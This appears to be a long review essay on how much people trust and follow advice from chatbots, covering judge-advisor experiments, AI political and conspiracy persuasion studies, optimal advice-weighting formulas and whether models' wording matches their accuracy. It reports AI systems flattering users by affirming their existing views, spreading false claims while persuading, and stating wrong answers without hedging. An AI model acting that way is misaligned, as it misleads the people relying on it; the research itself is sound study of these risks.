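agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the judge's accuracy and b is the advisor's. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54%. A 20-point difference in the advisors' accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

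Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people get a clearer signal of an advisor's accuracy by giving agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. On questions where the judge is 95% likely to be right, the two advisors will agree with the judge 77% and 59% of the time, a gap of 18 points, if they are as accurate on these questions as on the rest. On questions where the judge is guessing, both will agree half the time, so agreement can't show which advisor is more accurate.

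To test whether people can learn this way, Pescetelli and Yeung briefly showed 46 participants two boxes of dots and asked which held more. They adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Four recorded advisors said either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one advisor was always right when "sure", while the other was no more likely to be right when "sure" than when not. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

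Even without feedback, participants were influenced more by accurate advisors and by those whose stated confidence tracked their accuracy. The experiment found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, although with 23 people in each it could have missed a modest one. Participants also had plenty of practice, meeting each advisor 100 times.

This kind of learning fails when judge and advisor make the same mistakes, because every shared mistake looks like confirmation. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separately varied how accurate advisors were and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on agreement but not accuracy, while the advisors' influence depended on both. One advisor agreed with participants on 79% of their right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement should have made them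 slightly less confident. Even with feedback, participants were influenced more by advisors who agreed often than by equally accurate ones who agreed less.

In a third experiment, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed mostly when participants were already confident. Without feedback, that advisor had more influence than one whose agreement was unrelated to participants' confidence, but with feedback it had less. This supports the view that people use their own confidence to judge advisors, and shows that doing so can mislead them. A chatbot may well share its user's mistakes, since it learned from text written by people with the same misconceptions. A chatbot that tended to agree with whatever the user already believed would gain undeserved trust in the same way.

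### Discounting as sensible caution

The need for vigilance is also one defence of egocentric discounting. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that people in judge-advisor experiments would earn more if they took more advice. But outside the experiments, trusting too much can do serious harm, and Jaquiery suggests that genetic and cultural evolution may have favoured relying on one's own information by default.

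Even a small risk of dishonesty can justify discounting advice heavily. Suppose a man and an honest shop assistant each estimate how many tiles he needs, and both are typically off by 20. If their errors are independent, he should give the assistant's advice a weight of 0.5. Now suppose one assistant in ten adds 100 tiles to make a bigger sale, and he cannot tell which. The average squared error is 400 for his own estimates and 1,400 for the advice, so the weight that minimises his squared error falls to 400 / (400 + 1,400), or 0.22. This is less than the one-third weight people typically give advice. He could do better by discounting only the figures that look suspiciously high.

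Jaquiery tested whether people discount advice differently depending on the advisor. Participants dated historical events with help from two advisors that generated their advice in the same way. The instructions described one as always trying to help and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. Only 17 people remained after exclusions, but the experiment replicated an earlier one with the same result. It shows that people respond to a warning about an advisor's motives, but it cannot show that evolution set their default level of trust or that a default suited to human advisors suits software.

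### What checking requires

Vigilance corrects people's trust only if they can see an advisor's errors, remember them and easily check new advice. Sah and colleagues' participants learned the true weight within moments, but chatbot users may never find out whether an answer was right.

Even users who notice errors may not build a useful record of an advisor's accuracy. Participants in the dot experiment dealt with the same advisors repeatedly on a single task, but a chatbot user might ask about tax in March and a rash in May. A mistake about one is weak evidence of the chatbot's accuracy on the other, and the company may also have replaced the model in between.

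Checking an answer can also take more time or money than the answer seems to be worth. Measuring a wall takes a minute, but checking a legal answer may mean paying a lawyer, which the user was trying to avoid. If people check confident advisors least, as they did when they had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, they will do little to check a chatbot that always sounds sure. Comparing its answer with their own opinion is free, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't have an opinion, and if they only have a guess, the chatbot's agreement with it is no evidence that the chatbot is right.

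## The view that content matters more than manner

The heuristic and vigilance views are both about how people judge an advisor. The content view is that what the advice says, or simply having an answer, influences people more than how the advisor says it. The man tiling his bathroom might raise his order because the chatbot corrects one of his wall measurements. Or he might have no idea how many tiles to buy and take the chatbot's number so that he can place the order. In either case, he might have done the same if the chatbot had sounded less sure.

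These cases correspond to two versions of the view: that language models persuade by supplying many relevant claims, and that people take advice because it settles a hard question, whether or not it includes reasons.

### Persuading with many claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The conversations covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The model argued for a side the researchers had chosen, following one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model, for example, to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's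 moral values, or to provide facts and evidence.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts. They moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, compared with 8.3 points under the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the participant added about 0.4 points.

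The researchers also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect. They randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and a model told to use facts may also become better organised or sound more expert.

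In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models shifted political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. The researchers then limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and writing speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The loss of claims may not be the whole explanation, because slower, shorter messages may also have given people more time to think of counterarguments. But persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage. They used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges,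 and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the advantage.

Newer models may make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions from the 2025 experiments and found 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier work.

But telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people and found no overall gain. GPT-4.1 shifted the share of people on its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it.

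A more direct test is to remove facts altogether. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which a model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. When it was told to inform rather than persuade, it made much less effort to build rapport, yet belief still fell by 11.6 points. Facts also seem to matter in election campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) included experiments in Canada and Poland, where the models lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

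### False claims persuade too

Findings are mixed on whether persuasion through content favours true advice, which has more evidence to support it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

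In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The model had permission to lie, and 23% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger.

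In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief in the theory by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but now raised it by only 4.6. One reason was that in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often argued against it instead. Where it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before, apparently because it selected suggestive facts and left out context. The instruction protected people by changing what the model said, so this result is not evidence that people can spot false claims.

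True claims do seem to be more persuasive in some cases. In the first of these conspiracy experiments, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in people's first trials, language models persuaded them 82% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 60% when arguing for a wrong one, which is still a high rate of overreliance. People may have checked the arguments, as the vigilance view suggests, or right answers may come with better arguments.

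### Advice that settles a hard question

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice because it gives reasons. In May 2023, the researchers asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to his death if his body will stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, soon after its release, either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers left ChatGPT's reasons in for some participants and deleted them for others. They also told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The analysis covered 1,269 people.

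| Named advisor | Reasons given | Endorsed the sacrifice after advice for it | Endorsed the sacrifice after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 points with reasons and 54 points without them. Adding reasons had no statistically significant effect on either advisor's influence, although participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included them (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Ratings of how convincing an answer is may therefore be a poor guide to its influence.

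Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma distressing, take any advice as a way out, and justify their choice afterwards. They point out that people who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor. They think these participants were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority, but participants may also have held ChatGPT to a lower standard.

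The experiment did not record participants' judgments before they saw the advice and had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds. The analysis also left out participants who could not later identify the advice and the advisor. Some of them may have ignored the advice, in which case its true effect is smaller than the measured one.

An experiment with a moral dilemma can show that a bare answer is enough to influence people, but not whether they were wrong to follow it, because there is no agreed correct answer against which to measure overreliance. ChatGPT's argument may also have told participants nothing new, since most people can see for themselves that five lives are more than one and that pushing a stranger to his death is terrible. Reasons could matter more in factual advice. Someone tiling a wall, for example, may not know its measurements and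 can check the ones he is given. The experiment also did not vary ChatGPT's confidence or fluency, so it does not show that style makes no difference.

The two versions of the content view seem to conflict over whether reasons matter. In *Just the Facts*, the model had little effect when it told people that their theory was false without giving evidence, but in the dilemma, a recommendation without reasons had a large effect. Perhaps people need evidence to change a settled opinion but will accept a bare answer when they are undecided. Participants in the conspiracy experiment began by rating their theories at about 82 out of 100, whereas a dilemma leaves many people torn. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

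### Whether content and manner can be separated

Someone who cannot check 25 claims can still notice how many there are and conclude that the chatbot must know the subject. If claims persuade this way, their number is a shortcut much like polish, and the information-density results support the heuristic view instead. This fits the elaboration likelihood model from psychology. As *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, motivated people attend to the quality of arguments, while for distracted or unmotivated people the number of arguments can create an illusion of credibility.

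Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. In their experiments, people's sense that the persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have a partial reply. When they told the model to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. Belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as in the standard version. If people were simply impressed by the number of claims, the shorter version should have persuaded them less. How long the effects last also provides some evidence. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that after five to ten months the models had kept 14% of their effect,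 while human persuaders had kept 5%.

However, the conspiracy experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Participants may also have found 18 claims as impressive as 26. The version without facts also lost its citations and precise details and contained more stories, so it may have failed because it no longer looked expert.

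Research on rhetoric does not settle whether content matters more than manner. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, which is surprising if looking expert is enough to persuade people. But they found no clear benefit from appeals to logic.

A better test would keep the number of claims the same and vary their relevance. The chatbot could give the man five facts about his wall or five about the history of ceramics. If both lists persuaded him equally, he would be treating the claims as a sign of expertise. If only the facts about his wall persuaded him, their content would matter.

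### Where the three views disagree

Even if content matters most, people also respond to what they know about the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, even though its persuasion instructions stayed the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence, although a similar disclosure in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect. The vigilance view explains these drops in influence more easily than the content view does.

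The three views make different predictions about several questions that experiments can answer:

| Question | Heuristic view | Vigilance view | Content view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same answer persuade more when the model sounds surer? | Yes | Yes, until people see it make confident mistakes | Hardly |
| Does more polished prose persuade more when the reasons stay the same? | Yes | Only until people learn that polish says little about accuracy | Hardly |
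| Do irrelevant claims persuade as well as relevant ones? | Nearly, if there are as many | No, if people can evaluate them | No, if information is what persuades |
| Does adding reasons to a bare answer make it more persuasive? | Yes, even if the reasons are poor | Yes if they are good, no if they are bad | Yes if information persuades, hardly if people just want an answer |
| Do people follow a model less after seeing its mistakes? | Not much, if it still sounds sure | Yes | Not much, if its next answer is as informative or they still need one |

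The two versions of the content view differ most over bare answers, so two kinds of experiment can help decide between them: those that add or remove explanations for factual answers, and those in which the model says "I don't know". If people mainly want an answer, "I'm not sure, but 160" should influence the man with the tiles almost as much as "definitely 160", while "I don't know" would leave him with his own guess.

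## How much weight people give language models, and how much would be right

People typically move their estimates about a third of the way toward another person's advice. Two experiments published in 2026 found a slightly larger shift, about 40% of the way, when the advice came from AI or was labeled as AI. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the AI is, how accurate people are without it, and how often both make the same mistakes.

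### Measured weights

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people acted as city managers in an online game that was part of a university course. In each round, they made a forecast, such as how many applications a city grant programme would receive, then saw a recommendation and gave a final forecast. Each recommendation was labelled as coming from "enterprise AI" (the city's own system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, so the experiment shows how people respond to an AI label rather than to a real model's answers.

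Liu and Sinchaisri calculated people's reliance on the advice in two ways:

| Source on the label | Fitted weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two columns differ even on which source people relied on most. For the second column, the researchers calculated a weight for each round and averaged the results, so every round counted about equally. For the first, they found the single weight that best predicted all the final forecasts. This method counts each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the advice and the first forecast, so rounds in which the two were far apart have much more influence.

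Suppose someone moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 away in one round, and 70 units toward advice that is 100 away in another. The weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The fitted weight is 0.695, because it counts the second round 100 times as much as the first. The higher fitted weights in the experiment mean that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast. The usual figure of one-third comes from averages like those in the second column, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.38 to 0.44.

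The experiment doesn't show that people prefer one source to another. The 95% intervals for the fitted weight overlapped, running from 0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI and from 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert, and the average weights did not differ significantly. Everyone saw the sources in the same order, with different forecasting tasks for each, so any difference could have come from the order or the tasks.

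These weights apply only once people have seen the advice. In ten other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They did so in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and in a quarter of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the advice. An experiment that shows everyone the advice automatically may therefore overstate its influence on people who would have to ask for it.

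Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used advice written by language models. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on how their choices performed in a simulation. Each then saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their own. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 60% into high-risk products, and GPT-4o's put 20%. Participants knew only that an AI system had produced the portfolio they saw.

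After the advice, the two groups' high-risk shares differed by 13.7 percentage points, about a third of the 40-point difference between the recommendations. Across all 11 products, the difference in people's final choices was 37% of the difference in the recommendations. Because this measure compares randomly assigned groups, it excludes changes people would have made on a second look anyway.

Choi and colleagues also adapted the weight-of-advice measure to portfolios and found an average of 0.41. As with human advice, this average combines different responses. About 19% of participants changed nothing, and the rest moved about halfway toward the recommendation on average (0.51). Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

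Some participants overrated their own choices. Afterwards, 27% said they believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have discounted the advice because they were overconfident, or discounted it first and justified the decision later.

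Even so, the experiment can't show that people should have followed the advice more closely. The two recommendations contradicted each other, and the right mix of investments depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to take. The groups took different levels of risk, but their returns relative to risk did not detectably differ.

### More convincing, but no more influential

People's ratings of a model's advice can be a poor guide to its influence, as with ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The study had 572 participants, including the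 human advisors.

The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and gave facts and reasons more often. People found the model more trustworthy and rated its advice as more convincing by 0.91 standard deviations, which means its advice would get the higher rating in about 74% of random pairings. But donations averaged £25.8 after advice from the model, £28.3 after advice from a human and £30.4 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

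This doesn't mean people resisted the model. When advisors named an amount, the model suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9, so equal influence would have produced similar donations. The suggestions were also close to what people gave anyway. If people started at about £30 and moved 40% of the way to £36.7, they would give less than £3 more, and the model named an amount in only 64% of conversations. With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

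The model also affirmed what people already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Such agreement may please people, but it gives them no reason to change their minds. When asked to make the decision itself, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but it recommended far smaller donations when it talked to someone who had to part with the money.

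### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before language models became common, researchers debated whether people trust algorithms less than they trust other people. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones, either their own or another participant's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average than the human forecaster.

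Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers often cite this result as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, even though participants who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or had no preference. Logg and colleagues ran their own experiments on people who had not seen the algorithm perform. In one, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30.

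Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged other people's guesses. The label had a similar effect when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

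The two sets of findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. This might also explain why the AI labels in the city-manager game made no clear difference. Participants learned the correct answer after each round that measured reliance on a single source, so they could see when the advice was wrong.

People who know a subject well may start out less trusting. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's, because the algorithm's advice was worth following.

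People can trust an algorithm more than a person and still trust it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. By the researchers' benchmark, the right weights were 0.5 and 1.0, so participants gave both kinds of advice too little weight, and the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

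### Calculating the best weight

The man buying tiles can work out how much weight to give a chatbot if he knows how large its errors usually are compared with his own. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so knowing how far off one is reveals nothing about the other. Call the variance of his errors J and the variance of the chatbot's errors A. The variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. If he gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of his final estimate is

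(1 − w)² × J + w² × A

A small w leaves most of his own error in place, while a large one brings in most of the chatbot's. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

best weight = J / (J + A)

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives this rule for a judge and one advisor. If the man's errors have a standard deviation of 20 tiles and the chatbot's have one of 10, then the variances J and A are 400 and 100, and the best weight on the chatbot's estimate is 400 / 500, or 0.8. If he guessed 100 tiles and the chatbot's estimate was 160, he should order 148.

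He loses much more by giving the chatbot too little weight than by giving it too much:

| Weight on the advice | Typical error (tiles) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20.0 |
| 0.33 (the usual discount) | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 (best) | 8.9 |
| 1 (adopts it) | 10.0 |

A high weight therefore doesn't prove overreliance. If the man gives the chatbot a weight of 0.7, he is relying on it too little, even though 0.7 is about twice the usual weight for human advice. If he were a professional tiler and usually twice as accurate as the chatbot, the best weight would be 0.2, and the usual one-third would be too much.

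In practice, people have to guess how their accuracy compares with the advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze show that a weighted average often works well even when this guess is wrong. If the man thinks the ratio of the chatbot's variance to his own is three times what it is, he would give the chatbot a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. His typical error would then be 10.3 tiles, barely worse than if he had adopted the chatbot's answer. When people misjudge relative accuracy by more, a plain average or choosing the estimate that seems better can work best.

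The rule also supports the benchmark that Logg and colleagues used. If 314 people guess independently and equally well, the variance of their average is 1/314 of the variance of one person's guess. The best weight to give that average is then 314/315, so close to 1 that people might as well adopt the average.

### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

If a chatbot shares some of its user's mistakes, their errors are not independent. The formula then needs the covariance of their errors, C, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The variance of the final estimate gains an extra term, 2 × w × (1 − w) × C, and the best weight becomes

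best weight = (J − C) / (J + A − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.5, C = 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100. The best weight is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1, so the man should adopt the chatbot's answer and order 160.

Sharing mistakes with the chatbot is a reason for the man to follow it more closely, because with these numbers his guess behaves like the chatbot's answer with extra random error added. Mixing his guess back in can only make the answer worse. If the correlation were 0.6, the best weight on the chatbot's answer would be 1.08, and he should go slightly past that answer, to about 165, because his own guess would then exaggerate the error they share.

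Correlation between their errors shifts the best weighting toward whichever of the two is more accurate, which is not always the advisor. If the professional tiler's errors had a standard deviation of 10 and the chatbot's 20, the same correlation of 0.5 would lower the best weight on the chatbot from 0.2 to 0. If both were equally accurate, the best weight would stay at 0.5, but combining their answers would help less.

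If the man overlooked the correlation and used a weight of 0.8, his typical error would be 10.6 tiles, slightly worse than the best possible 10. But he would believe it was only 8.9, so overconfidence might be the more serious result. People do seem to overlook such correlations. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not account for how much those predictions overlapped with their own knowledge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, that the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

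### Why an overconfident advisor can still help

An advisor who exaggerates its accuracy may receive too much weight and still improve people's answers. Suppose the chatbot's typical error is 15 tiles, but it says it is usually within 5. If the man's own typical error is 20 and he believes the chatbot, he gives it a weight of 400 / (400 + 25), or 0.94, when the best weight is 400 / (400 + 225), or 0.64. His typical error falls to 14.2 tiles, which is much better than he would have done alone, though the best weight would have lowered it to 12. If the chatbot's typical error were 30 and it made the same claim, his typical error would rise to 28, and he would have been better off ignoring it.

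People usually give advice less weight than their own judgment, which protects them against many bad advisors. If a person's errors and the advisor's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, moving a third of the way toward the advice improves the person's estimates on average as long as the advisor's typical error is less than about 2.2 times the person's own. Adopting the advice outright helps only if the advisor is more accurate than the person.

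An early experiment with language models suggests that an overconfident assistant can help people forecast. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on the last day of the year. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like an expert forecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that did not give forecasts.

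When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant the six questions directly, its answers were 13% to 471% too high. Yet the people who used it had 28% less error than the control group, while those who used the careful assistant had 24% less. The difference between the two assistants was too small to distinguish from chance, but it depended heavily on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

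The overconfident assistant may have helped because many people had little idea of the answers. Its forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, but a rough figure is much better than a blind guess. On that question, its users' average error was 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Its forecast for the dollar-rouble exchange rate was 70% too high, and its users did slightly worse than the control group on that question (0.78 versus 0.67).

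This experiment doesn't show that overconfidence is harmless. The instructions changed the assistant's forecasts as well as its tone, and no group received the same forecasts in more modest wording. The researchers also didn't record what people would have forecast before they consulted the assistant, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave it.

### What a study needs to show that reliance is excessive

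To show that people give a model too much weight, a study needs more than the weight itself:

- The correct answers, which the pension and donation experiments did not have.
- People's accuracy without the advice, either from their first estimates or from a separate group that never saw it.
- The model's accuracy on the same questions, and how closely its errors match people's. If either tends to guess too high or too low, the formula for correlated errors still gives the best weight, provided that the researcher replaces the variances with average squared errors and C with the average product of the two errors.
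- Enough questions to estimate all this reliably. A model might do well on six questions by luck.

In one set of rounds in the city-manager game, participants appear to have relied too little on the AI. They saw two AI recommendations, and their final forecasts missed the correct answers by 30.3 on average. If they had ignored their own forecasts and averaged the two recommendations, they would have missed by 25.0. But the researchers chose those recommendations, so the result can't show whether people rely too little on real models.

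On multiple-choice questions, the researcher has to compare how often the person and the model are right when they disagree. People who accept many of the model's wrong answers, like Cleo in the earlier example, may still do better than if they followed it less often.

People can give an algorithm the right weight on average and still make serious mistakes. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people give an algorithm much the same weight on every question, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the man should give the chatbot a weight of 0.8 for ordinary walls, but only 0.2 for walls with odd corners that he has seen and it hasn't. If he buys tiles for equal numbers of both kinds and always uses 0.5, his average weight is right, but he relies on the chatbot too little for every ordinary wall and too much for every odd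 one.

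## Whether a model's wording matches its accuracy

People could decide how far to follow each of a chatbot's answers if its wording showed which ones to doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example in which it did not. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

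The model gave three different dates, all of them wrong. The contradictions suggest that it had little internal confidence in any of them, yet it stated each date without a hedge, so each read like a fact. A model's accuracy, its internal confidence and the confidence its words convey can all differ, so researchers measure them separately.

### Measuring what a model "believes" and what it conveys

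Researchers measure accuracy by marking answers against a key. Internal confidence is harder to measure, and there are two common methods.

One way to measure a model's internal confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", and a model that gives B a probability of 0.7 has an internal confidence of 0.7 in B. But many companies hide these probabilities, and the method works less well for longer answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

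The second method is to ask the same question repeatedly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, took a model's answer, sampled 20 more, and counted how many contradicted the first:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / answers sampled)

If a chatbot says that a bathroom needs 160 tiles and 8 of its next 20 answers contradict this, its internal confidence is 0.6. This measures consistency, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it all 20 times.

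The confidence that words convey depends on the reader. When a model states its confidence as a number, researchers can use that number, but when it hedges, they estimate from the wording alone how likely a reader would think the answer is to be right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid people to rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. They point out that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. Any single number for a hedge is therefore an average over readers who disagree.

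Researchers can compare a model's wording with its internal confidence to see whether the wording reflects the model's uncertainty, or with its accuracy to see whether users can rely on the wording. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if it has high confidence in false answers and words them confidently.

### Early chatbots rarely hedged

Yona and colleagues scored GPT and Gemini models on how closely their wording matched their internal confidence. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the score weights every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1 equally, and those levels fall short of complete certainty by 0.5 on average. Under ordinary instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged. When told to hedge if unsure, the best model scored 0.70, but models often hedged answers they were confident in and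 stated ones they were unsure of without hedging.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared wording with accuracy in answers to 284 multiple-choice questions from nine models in the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Across the other prompts, most of which asked for such expressions, 20% of answers contained strong wording, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained hedges. The strongly worded answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged answers 68% of the time, so the wording was only a weak guide to accuracy.

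Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a model's answer. People relied on strongly worded answers and on plain ones, with openings such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. An answer that leaves out uncertainty therefore sounds about as sure as one that claims certainty.

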